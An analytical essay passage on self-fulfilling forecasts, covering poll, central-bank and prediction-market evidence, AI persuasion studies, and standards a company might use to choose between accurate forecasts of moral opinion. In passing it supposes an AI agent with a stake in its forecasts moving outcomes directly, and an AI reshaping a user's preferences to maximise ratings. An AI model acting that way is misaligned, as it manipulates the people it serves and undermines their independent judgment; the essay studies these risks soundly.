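Unlike a count of past choices, which is evidence of what people have done, a forecast is only as reliable as its source. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017) tested the effect of forecasts. Forty people played 180 rounds of a game in which they earned real money by inflating a virtual balloon, at a growing risk of losing it. Messages that the odds might get better or worse in later rounds changed how much risk people took, and the effect lasted even though the odds never changed. But the players' behaviour did not influence the odds, so the experiment provides little evidence about announced majorities.

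Someone who hears a forecast that support for a view will grow from 35% of adults today to 78% in twenty years learns both the current level of support and its direction. Sparkman and Walton call information about such trends "dynamic norms". They reported in *Psychological Science* in 2017 that it promotes sustainable behaviour even where that behaviour goes against the current norm. Van de Rijt's participants saw only a level, so his figures may understate the effect a trusted forecast could have.

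*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) reports that people still follow the crowd when bots are involved. An AI that forecasts national opinion differs from such a bot because it describes the whole population rather than acting as one more member of the crowd. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models something closer to that, a group of people and AI systems that learn from each other's beliefs. Its critical quantity is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of agents and the two λs measure how much the people and the AI systems trust each other. The simulated groups converged on the truth when this quantity was 0.9, but at 1.1 they converged on a false belief in all 15 runs. The threshold is 1, as it is for the slope. The outcome outside the simulation would depend on how much real people and AI systems trust each other, which the simulation can't show.

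### From a quick answer to a considered view

Whether an announced majority creates a real one seems to depend less on whether the question is political than on how new it is, how evenly people would divide on it, and whether they gain from agreeing with each other. The experiments only partly support the idea that opinions on familiar political questions are harder to change than tastes and conventions. Petitions are the closest thing in these experiments to familiar politics, and a ten-thousandfold difference in signatures changed willingness to sign by only five points. But the political statements in Macy's experiment readily switched sides, and opinions of van de Rijt's wallpapers and tunes, which are purely matters of taste, returned to roughly where they would have been anyway.

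By that standard, eating meat is a poor subject for a self-fulfilling forecast, because most adults have heard the arguments and have a habit at stake. An unfamiliar philosophical question, such as whether a huge population of barely happy people is better than a small and very happy one, looks more like the statements Macy and colleagues chose.

None of these experiments tests philosophical judgments made after careful thought, and none follows opinion for decades. Their participants mostly gave quick answers on a screen, with no chance to read the arguments, talk them over or change their minds. An announced majority might influence people less if they thought more, as seems to have happened in Macy's second experiment. But its influence could grow over time, because people who change their minds go on to influence others.

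A rough calculation shows how much this second effect could matter. Suppose each point by which a forecast exceeds the baseline moves people by 0.25 points directly, about what van de Rijt found, and each extra point of support moves the rest of the public by another 0.5 points over the following years. The first 0.25 then adds 0.125, which adds about 0.06, and so on, for a total of 0.5, so support rises only half as far as the forecast requires. If each extra point of support instead moves the rest of the public by 0.8 points, roughly the slope in the urn experiment, the total is 1.25, and several forecasts could come true. A short experiment measures only the first 0.25, which is the same in both cases.

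## Public forecasts outside the laboratory

Real forecasts can circulate for years while people argue about them, so field data could capture slow social effects that a short experiment misses. But it is much harder to tell what caused the result. Suppose an AI forecasts that 70% of people will hold a certain view in 2046, and that year's survey finds 70%. Opinion may have been heading there anyway, or it might have been 45% without the forecast. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because both explanations would fit the data even if a thousand other forecasts also came true.

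Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts doesn't show whether the forecasts affected them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the forecast looks correct. But patients with high estimates are sicker, and more of them would have died even if no doctor had seen the estimates. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) therefore proposes assigning predictions at random while collecting data. The groups that receive different predictions then differ otherwise only by chance, so a large enough difference in outcomes must come from the predictions.

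Nobody assigns national forecasts at random, so the best field evidence comes from cases where geography, timing or a change in the law meant that some people saw a forecast and similar people didn't.

### Election polls

A candidate who is gaining support for reasons unrelated to the polls will lead in the polls and then win more votes, which looks just like a bandwagon effect. An underdog effect is no easier to spot, because races often tighten without one.

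A French voting reform provided an unusually clean test. Some of France's overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had made the result public, until the reform moved their vote earlier. In 2015 Rebecca Morton, Daniel Muller, Lionel Page and Benno Torgler estimated that knowing the exit polls had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were also more likely to back the expected winner. These voters were reacting to a nearly certain result that they could hardly change, so an ordinary poll would probably affect them less.

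Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues matched the release dates of Swiss pre-referendum polls to daily records of postal votes in Geneva, and found that turnout rose sharply just after a poll showed a close race. By the same logic, a poll showing a large lead lowers turnout. The predicted result then becomes more likely if the losing side gives up, but less likely if the winning side gets complacent. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a 2014 paper by Rothschild and Malhotra for the view that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated.

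None of these studies found an election in which two different forecasts would each have come true. In theory, this is most likely in a race with three candidates. Suppose 40% of voters support one candidate, and the other 60% are split between two rivals, both of whom they prefer to the first. If a poll shows one rival ahead of the other, supporters of the trailing rival have a reason to switch, and the leading rival wins. If the poll had shown the rivals in the opposite order, the other one would have won. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber showed in 1993 that elections of this kind can have several equilibria. Voters in these elections want to coordinate, as players in the naming games did, and they can do so without changing their opinions of the candidates.

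Some countries restrict the publication of polls shortly before a vote, partly because nobody would have time to correct a misleading one. Italy bans publication in the last 15 days, and France bans it on the day of the vote and the day before. Canada had a three-day ban until its Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 for violating freedom of expression. A ban doesn't restore the no-forecast baseline, because voters still remember the last poll they saw and parties can still commission private ones.

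### Central banks and inflation

Central banks openly try to make their forecasts come true. If workers and firms expect prices to rise by 2% a year, they build 2% into wages and prices, which helps to produce inflation of 2%. If they expected 6%, they would build in 6% instead. Central banks publish a target, and forecasts of inflation returning to it, to tell everyone which figure to expect.

Announcing a forecast is only part of the method. In 2000 Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only about 0.8 points for each point of expected inflation. When expected inflation rose, borrowing therefore became cheaper after allowing for inflation, people spent more, and in their model the expectation could cause the inflation. They estimated that after 1979 the Federal Reserve raised rates by about two points for each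 point, which in the model rules out self-fulfilling rises in inflation. The central bank used its interest rate to reduce several possible paths for inflation to one, and didn't depend on people believing its forecast.

Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson found evidence of anchoring in British bond prices, which reveal what investors expect inflation to be many years ahead. Those expectations moved with economic news until the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, after which they barely responded to it. The comparison is informative, but other things in Britain also changed after 1997. A credible target also can't hold inflation down by itself. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, when the target was 2%.

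The Bank of England's inflation target is the closest existing example of an institution deliberately selecting a self-fulfilling forecast. Britain's government sets the target in public and the Bank has a legal duty to pursue it, although whether such a mandate makes a selection legitimate is a separate question. An AI company that forecasts moral opinion has no such mandate, and it has no equivalent of an interest rate to steer opinion back if the public settles on a different figure.

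### Prediction markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Anyone with enough money can move the price for reasons unrelated to the event, which gives researchers some of the variation they need.

For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in markets on the website Manifold. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to push the price up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. This opened a gap of 10 points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. Other traders closed a quarter of the gap within a week, but 5.6 points remained after 60 days. Markets recovered faster if they had more traders, and perhaps if the same question was also on the rival site Metaculus. On average only 27 people had traded in each market, so some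 of the gap may have lasted just because few people were there to correct it.

The record in larger markets is more reassuring. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that earlier documented attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on the platform Polymarket and, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), pushed up his odds for a time. Trump won, but the odds and the result don't show whether the bet helped him.

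Voters can react to odds only if they see them, and news organisations are now showing them far more often. CNN agreed in December 2025 to use data from the market operator Kalshi across its television and digital coverage, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with Polymarket. The Dow Jones chief executive called the odds a source of insight into "collective beliefs about future events", according to the media newsletter Status. The odds reflect the beliefs of people who bet, and CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that these people aren't demographically representative.

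In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) linked 173.7 million trades to 6,990 news articles and looked for price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, articles cited the market's odds about 33% more often than was usual for that market. The same news event could have caused both the trading and the coverage, so this doesn't prove that traders can get coverage by moving prices. Ibrahim and Zaki also divided the money that typically accompanied a five-point move by the chance that the press cited the market. The result was between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because markets that are cheap to move seldom make the news. Most traders couldn't afford that, but a wealthy campaign donor could.

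The evidence shows that public forecasts make the news, but not that they change outcomes. Maryland's elections chief told AFP he worried that lopsided odds could depress turnout, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Nechepurenko says that showing a market mattered requires an estimate of how much the outcome changes when the price does, which is the slope of the response function. He expects donors, party officials and journalists to respond more than ordinary voters. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw, for example, rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the day after his June 2024 debate. Biden did withdraw, but the people deciding whether to abandon him had also watched the debate, so his withdrawal doesn't show that the odds influenced them.

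High odds on prediction markets don't guarantee a result. Levy's *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reports that the markets heavily favoured a losing candidate in the 2026 primary for governor of Wisconsin. In November they failed to predict a Democratic win in South Carolina, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A failed forecast can still change opinion on other questions, such as whether the election was fair. When Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, online influencers cited the odds in his favour as evidence of fraud.

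Kalshi defends its markets by saying that events they give a 60% chance happen nearly 60% of the time. That is a good answer to critics who think the odds are inaccurate, but not to those who think the odds influence elections, because a market that helped its favourites to win could have the same record.

Traders have made their own bets come true in one narrow type of market. Polymarket offered contracts on an asset's price a very short time ahead, and some traders who held them bought or sold the asset itself just before the deadline to push its price to the side that paid. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found that this manipulation fell sharply after Polymarket began using an average price over time. These traders could change the outcome directly, so they didn't need anyone to believe a forecast. An AI agent with a stake in its own forecasts might be able to do the same.

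### Investors who follow an oracle

Stock markets have had trusted oracles for much longer. When Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway buys a share, other investors copy it and the price goes up, so he appears to have been right that the share was worth more. If the business then earns less than people hoped, the price falls again.

His warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose he says that private equity funds, which buy companies that aren't traded on a stock exchange, are a bad investment. Some investors withdraw, and the value of the funds falls, as he predicted. With less money, the funds invest only in their best prospects, so their later returns improve. His forecast would look correct after a few months but might look wrong after several years. He could prove his skill more clearly with sealed forecasts that nobody acted on, but those wouldn't show the effect of publishing.

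An oracle's influence on share prices is often temporary because companies eventually report their earnings, whatever investors believed. Moral opinion has no comparable check, so a mistake that a forecast spreads could last much longer.

### How much influence AI has now

AI forecasters are close to the best human forecasters in accuracy on questions that are resolved soon. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them on ForecastBench, a continuing test in which models and people predict future events. In October 2025, its superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had an average squared error of about 0.08, while the best model had about 0.10. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The institute's trend line projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. But accuracy on events a few months away is a poor guide to accuracy on moral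 opinion in twenty years. GPT-4o's forecast of opinion on same-sex relations, described earlier, missed by 14 points over just three years.

Many people already ask chatbots about contested questions. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed British adults after the 2024 general election and found that about a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one for information relevant to their vote.

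Conversation with a language model can move opinion considerably. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Established loyalties shifted less in a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same month, where a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her. The models in both studies argued for a position and didn't forecast what other people would come to think, so the results don't measure how far an AI's forecasts can move opinion.

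A rough calculation suggests that an AI's forecast would reach too few people today to make itself come true. Suppose the 13% of voters in the British survey all heard the forecast and responded as van de Rijt's participants did, by a quarter of a point for each point announced. National opinion would move directly by about 0.03 points for each point announced. Even if later conversations multiplied that by five, as in the stronger of the two cases calculated earlier, the total would be only 0.16, and a forecast needs a ratio of 1 to come true. Under the same assumptions, the AI would have to reach about 80% of the public. News coverage could extend its reach that far, since people who never trade now see betting odds on television.

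No one has documented a case of an AI forecast settling a collective opinion. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because hardly anyone has collected data that could reveal it. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset built to study whether predictions change the outcomes they describe.

### What a test would need

An AI company could collect some. It could show a forecast of 20% to a random half of the users who asked about eating animals and 70% to the rest, then survey both groups later. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the approximate number of people needed in each group:

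N = 3.84 × (2S − S²) / (2D²)

S is the sum of the two groups' rates of endorsement, D is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 45% of one group and 50% of the other endorsed the view, N would be about 770. If the rates were 49% and 50%, N would be about 19,000. At these sizes, an average result just reaches the threshold, so a study would miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling the size of each group raises the chance of detecting the effect to about 80%.

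Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so slightly that they detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily get large samples, but keeping the groups separate is much harder. People who saw a forecast of 20% would talk to people who saw 70%, and both would hear the same politicians, so the difference between the groups would shrink even if the forecasts were changing opinion across the whole country. To measure that wider effect, the company would have to give different forecasts to whole towns or countries, which would leave far fewer units to compare.

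Exclusive media deals might create similar variation by accident. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* reports that CNN's contract with Kalshi bars it from mentioning Polymarket's odds, so its viewers may see different figures from readers of *The Wall Street Journal*. But those audiences already differed in their politics, and a researcher would have to look for times when the two markets' odds diverged for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

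The method is also hard to apply to slow effects, because it assumes that outcomes appear quickly. A survey after one year would capture only a small early part of a twenty-year effect.

To show that it had a choice of accurate forecasts, the company would have to see each forecast come true in the group that received it. A clear difference between the groups wouldn't be enough. If 45% of those shown a forecast of 20% endorsed the view, and 50% of those shown a forecast of 70% did, the forecasts would have influenced people, but both would have been wrong.

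## What should guide the choice

If an AI company ran such a test and found two forecasts that would each come true, it would need a standard other than accuracy to choose between them. In the worked example about eating animals, the two forecasts are 22% and 78%, and the baseline without a forecast is 35%. Work on recommendation systems, game theory, ethics and democracy offers at least six possible standards, and they don't all favour the same forecast.

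### Least interference

The most cautious standard is to publish whichever accurate forecast changes opinion least. Here that is 22%, which is 13 points from the no-forecast baseline, while 78% is 43 points away. The baseline also lies in the low forecast's basin of attraction.

The best argument for this standard is that nobody asked the company to change people's minds about animals. If it can't avoid some effect, it can at least keep it small. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies a similar idea to systems that choose what people see online. It compares how a system shifts people's preferences with the "natural" shifts that would occur if the system picked items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no system. Engineers can then penalise systems whose shifts are far from the natural ones, although this will also penalise some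 harmless systems.

A weakness of this standard is its reliance on the baseline, which nobody can observe once the AI has published a forecast. The standard selects 22% if the baseline is 49% and 78% if it is 51%, but a survey of 1,000 people can't reliably tell 49% from 51% today, let alone in 2046. With either baseline, the interference is also at least 27 points whichever forecast is chosen, leaving aside the unstable forecast of 50%.

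The main difficulty with least interference is that it entrenches current opinion. The company has to estimate the baseline largely from current attitudes, and a low forecast discourages people from changing them. If a trusted forecaster had followed this rule in 1780, when few people in Britain publicly opposed the slave trade, it would have predicted continued acceptance and might have helped cause it.

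Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how this kind of anchoring could work. Each person in the model has an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls them back towards it. As circumstances change, so do the values that suit them best. If circumstances change steadily and everyone is alike, the equations imply that people's values lag 1 + α/λ times as far behind the best-suited ones as they would without an assistant, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its estimate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the lag is six times as large. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero don't assume that the best-suited values are morally right. An AI that based each year's forecast on old surveys could similarly slow moral change, whether or not the change was an improvement.

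People may also overvalue the standard. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review evidence that people favour an option merely because it is the current one. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it and 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58% wanted to keep their service and 6% wanted the more reliable one.

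Bostrom and Ord suggest checking for this bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks it would be bad for an AI to raise endorsement from 35% to 78% should say whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they need some reason to think that 35% happens to be about right. The question raises a problem for least interference, because publishing 22% lowers endorsement by 13 points.

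A defender can reply that 35% needn't be the best level, and that the objection is to the company causing the change. Bostrom and Ord allow for moral constraints of that sort, and in a passage quoted on LessWrong's *reversal test* page they say that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified. But if causing change is the problem, publishing nothing is better than publishing either forecast. The argument then supports designing the forecaster to avoid the choice more than it supports publishing 22%.

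### Payoffs and risk

Game theorists have faced a similar problem for decades. Many games have several equilibria, outcomes that no player can improve on by changing only their own strategy, and the theory of rational play doesn't determine which one to expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria for choosing among them in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, and two of those criteria are still standard.

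A small game shows the difference between them. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives the payoffs below for two unnamed actions. Suppose the payoffs apply to two colleagues who both privately think eating animals is wrong and must each decide whether to say so at work.

| | The other speaks up | The other stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
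| Speak up | 4 | 0 |
| Stay quiet | 3 | 2 |

A colleague who switches alone does worse, getting 3 instead of 4 if both were speaking up, and 0 instead of 2 if both were staying quiet. Speaking up together is *payoff-dominant* because both colleagues get 4 instead of 2. Staying quiet together is *risk-dominant*, which means that staying quiet is the better action for someone who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Its average payoff is then 2.5, compared with 2 for speaking up. Speaking up is the better action only for a colleague who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will speak up too.

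The best defence of risk dominance is a 1993 result by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, described in *Playing it Safe* (2023). It applies to games with two players and two actions, where each player sees the payoffs with a tiny private error. A player on the verge of switching actions can't tell whether the other has seen slightly better or worse payoffs, and so considers the other's two actions about equally likely. As the error shrinks towards zero, this reasoning leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

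But a trusted public forecast removes the doubt that makes playing safe sensible. A colleague who hears that most people will speak up, and knows that everyone else has heard it too, no longer has to guess what the others will do. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) studies what happens when groups of players can switch together. In two-by-two coordination games, the payoff-dominant equilibrium then prevails in the long run whenever there is one, whereas a standard earlier model without joint moves selects the risk-dominant one. A forecast that everyone hears is more like a group switching together than individuals switching one at a time. This gives a forecaster an argument for choosing the better outcome, which people might never dare to reach on their own.

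The outcome also depends on how people feel about risk. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), populations of sufficiently bold learners settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently cautious ones settle on the one with the best worst-case payoff. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang mix the two types. In one of their examples, the bold 30% will speak up if just over 2% of people do, while the cautious 70% wait for 88%. Only the bold speak up, and the average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would get if nobody spoke. A hopeful forecast that moves only the bold could therefore leave people worse off than no forecast.

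Manning and Horton (2026) apply these criteria to many games in *General Social Agents*. They sampled 1,500 variants of a game in which two players each pick a number to earn money, and used a version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to select one equilibrium in each of 1,487. Of these, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, so there was nothing to select. In the rest, they report, the procedure picked a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. An equilibrium can be both, and 1,026 is slightly more than the 1,020 games that remained, so the figures don't give an exact count of conflicts between the two criteria. They suggest that in about two-thirds of the remaining games, the selected equilibrium wasn't the best one for both players. Most of that two-thirds probably had no payoff-dominant equilibrium, since the procedure screens for outcomes that are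 better for everyone before it considers risk.

The animal question has the same problem. The two colleagues want the same outcome, but a livestock farmer and an animal rights campaigner don't, so neither 22% nor 78% is payoff-dominant. Neither is risk-dominant, because the border between the basins is at 50%, and someone with no idea how many others will endorse the view has no more reason to expect one outcome than the other. Both forecasts also recover equally well from small errors. If followers were a little harder to persuade, so that it took predicted support of 55% to win over half of them, the border would move up to about 62% and the tie would break, because the low forecast would have the larger basin.

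Trivedi and colleagues use the term *equilibrium selection risk* for the danger that a powerful AI system tips a society into a bad equilibrium that is hard or impossible to leave. This shifts attention from finding the best outcome to avoiding the worst mistake. If the view about animals is right and the AI publishes 22%, a great many animals suffer needlessly. If the view is wrong and the AI publishes 78%, people give up food they enjoy, and some lose their livelihoods, for no benefit. Deciding which mistake is worse requires some account of whose welfare counts.

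### Welfare

Welfare is an excellent standard for the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, because nearly everyone is better off with calm than with panic. Forecasters should presumably consider how their forecasts affect people's lives when those effects are large.

The colleagues' payoffs don't settle the animal question, because they assume that everyone would like the view to win and they leave out the animals. If those payoffs applied to the whole public, with people meeting at random, the average would be 3.05 at 78%, compared with 2.02 at 35% and 1.93 at 22%. Someone who counts animal suffering heavily will also favour 78%, but someone who doesn't count it at all may well favour 22%. The public wanted the forecast as a hint about how much animals matter, and the company would have to decide this before it could choose the forecast.

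It could try to avoid this by asking only whether people would be satisfied with the result. If the forecast is 78%, 78% of adults endorse the view and live in a society where most people agree with them. If the forecast is 22%, 78% reject the view and are also in the majority, so satisfaction measured this way is exactly the same.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the general problem of serving people whose preferences an AI can change. In their simplest example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate this at −100, but once converted he would rate each further exposure at 100. An AI that maximizes the total of his ratings at the time of each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that follows his original preferences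 won't, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome, so the mathematics alone can't show which of Bob's preferences should count.

Another option is to give some weight to both earlier and later preferences, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed for choices that change a person's values. Suppose the company counts what people think without a forecast, when 35% endorse the view, and also what they would think after each forecast. The later preferences don't favour either forecast, because 78% of people would be content after each one. Any weight on the earlier preferences, however small, therefore leads the company to choose the 22% forecast, since 65% of people don't endorse the view without a forecast. Least interference selects the same forecast.

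Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Some lead the AI to influence people in ways that seem objectionable, and the others are so cautious that in many situations the AI may do nothing. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But friends who help each other know each other well and can apologise or change course. That is harder for a company that has publicly forecast what a whole country will believe.

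### Reflective endorsement

The company could base its choice on what people would accept after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and talking them over, rather than on its own judgment of the question. This treats the public as the authority on its own values without tying the forecast to opinions people hold out of habit.

Suppose the company recruits twenty groups of adults, gives each a month with the same experts and evidence, and shows them no forecast. If endorsement ends near 60% in every group, the standard favours 78% over 22%, because 78% is 18 points from the considered figure and 22% is 38 points from it. Here the standard contradicts least interference. But if ten groups end near 30% and ten near 75%, deliberation has more than one endpoint, perhaps because early speakers swayed the rest. Averaging the results would give about 53%, which no group reached.

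How the company designs the month of deliberation matters too. A visit to a slaughterhouse might change more minds than a lecture, and so might a visit to a family farm that is about to close. Some experiences take longer than a month. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that certain experiences change people in ways they can't fully appreciate beforehand. Someone who has not eaten meat for ten years might judge the question differently from someone who has only read about it, and it isn't obvious which of them is better informed.

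Even if all the groups agreed, publishing 78% would give the rest of the public the conclusion without the deliberation. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that when many people rely on similar AI systems, their beliefs can converge because they share a source, without explicit agreement or deliberation. The public would then hold a view it would have accepted on reflection, but most people wouldn't have reflected. That may be good enough for a national policy on food safety, but it is less satisfying on a moral question, where people usually want their own reasons.

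### Openness

A company that can't tell which consensus is better might prefer the one that people could most easily abandon if it turned out to be a mistake. Trivedi and colleagues lend this some support, since they care less about which equilibrium a society reaches than about how it selects equilibria and later reconsiders them. In *Agentic Digital Twins*, Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite danger, which they call performative lock-in, where a system shapes what it measures until its measurements confirm its model and alternatives disappear. An AI that forecast moral opinion, wrote the survey questions and advised people between surveys would be at some risk of this.

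In the worked example, the two forecasts are equally open, because each leaves a minority of 22% and is 28 points from the border beyond which opinion would move to the other side. But if only 85% of the public reacted, the stable forecasts would be 25% and 68%, with the border at 55%. At 68%, about a third of adults would still disagree, and a swing of 13 points would reverse the consensus. At 25%, only a quarter would disagree, and reversing the consensus would take a swing of 30 points. A company that valued openness would therefore choose 68%, while one that valued stability would choose 25% for the same reasons.

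Besides how easily people could change their minds, it matters whether they could undo what they did in the meantime. If 78% of adults turned against livestock farming and later changed their minds, they could breed herds again, though some farming communities would be gone. If 22% opposed livestock farming for thirty years and the public then came to agree with them, nothing could be done for the animals already slaughtered. Comparing these losses again requires a judgment about how much animals matter.

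Keeping a question open also isn't always good. A society would have more disagreement if a third of its people still defended slavery than if no one did, but nobody should want an AI to preserve that disagreement. The case for openness is strongest when the arguments are new or evenly balanced, and it weakens as the evidence comes in.

### Truth

The AI could instead work out which view has better support and publish the forecast that leads people to it. If the arguments against raising animals for food are stronger, it publishes 78%, and if they are weaker, 22%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so choosing this way would not reduce accuracy. A forecaster who knew that one of two accurate forecasts would spread a serious moral error seems to have good reason to prefer the other.

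But the AI would have to know the answer already. If it did, it could publish its arguments for people to check, instead of influencing them with a forecast that gives them nothing to check. And if the AI were wrong, the public's agreement would make it look right, because anyone who doubted the view in 2046 would have to explain why 78% of adults had come to accept it.

A large majority can be strong evidence. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet proved that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than one person, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 such people are each right 60% of the time, their errors partly cancel out and the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 follow the same forecast, the majority reflects only one judgment and is only as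 reliable as the forecaster. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, so is the majority, whether it consists of 101 people or a hundred million.

A forecast can do most of this damage even if only some people follow it. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann consider groups in which each person independently follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. They report that a very large group is almost certain to be right only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is how often each person is right when judging alone. When the leader is wrong, all the followers are wrong too, so the correct votes among everyone else must make up a majority of the whole group.

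For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is one in six. If 30% of the 101 people follow a forecaster who is no better than they are, the majority's reliability falls from 98% to about 62%. The limit never rises above one half, even if everyone else is infallible. In the worked example, 60% of adults follow the forecast, so the majority view mostly reflects the forecaster's judgment and provides very little evidence about animals.

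If 61 of the 101 independent judges endorse a view and 40 reject it, someone who began undecided should now think the view about 5,000 times as likely to be right as wrong. If everyone instead endorses it because an 80% reliable AI predicted they would, the odds are only 4 to 1. If the AI published its forecast because of an accident of training or a quirk of its scoring rule, the consensus is no evidence that the view is right.

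People aren't independent even without an AI. They read the same newspapers, grow up with the same food and hear the same arguments. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this undermines the classic theorem in almost all real cases, and they defend a weaker one in which larger groups are more reliable but never infallible. If the shared evidence is misleading, a larger group becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The 98% is therefore a best case, and a national consensus on eating animals would have been weaker evidence than that even if nobody had forecast it. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which some people deny for moral questions.

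### Training on the consensus it caused

The damage can grow if a later AI learns from the opinions that an earlier one produced. Suppose the first AI has reasons that justify 4 to 1 odds for the view, or 80% confidence. It publishes a forecast of 78%, and public opinion comes to match it. A second AI learns the same reasons but mistakes the new consensus for separate evidence of equal strength, so it multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If a third AI repeats the mistake, it reaches 64 to 1, or 98%, even though nobody has learned anything new about animals.

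*The Lock-in Hypothesis* identifies the same double counting in its model of people and AI systems, where people treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own although it learned that opinion partly from them. With one AI and 100 people, this double counting is enough to lock in a false belief if each side gives the other's reported confidence more than a tenth of full weight. This condition isn't necessarily easier to meet with millions of users, because people and AI systems may trust each individual less as the group grows.

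A simulation in the same paper used 100 copies of a small language model to play members of the public, with views on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted a supposed expert, another copy of the model, which formed its views by summarising theirs. On each of four topics, opinion ended at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, although on one topic it had begun close to 0.5. No outside evidence entered the simulation, so the expert's confidence came entirely from the group. However, copies of one model may be far more suggestible than people.

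The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers analysed about 740,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT, after removing many that looked automated. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to shrink after each of three model updates, but over the whole year it grew among users of the cheaper model, GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

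Developers can't solve the problem just by removing AI-written text from their training data. As *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, this doesn't make the people who wrote the remaining text independent again. Every answer in the 2046 survey could come from a person and still reflect the 2026 forecast.

Slower retraining may help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from each other and from an AI that averages their opinions. It compares the belief everyone eventually reaches with the average of what people knew before they influenced each other. Given realistic uncertainty about who listens to whom, some ways of weighting different groups in the training data reliably improve on having no AI if the AI updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. Several AIs that each learn from a local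 community or a single topic also improve learning, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. Moral opinion changes over decades, while companies release new models every few months, which looks more like the fast case.

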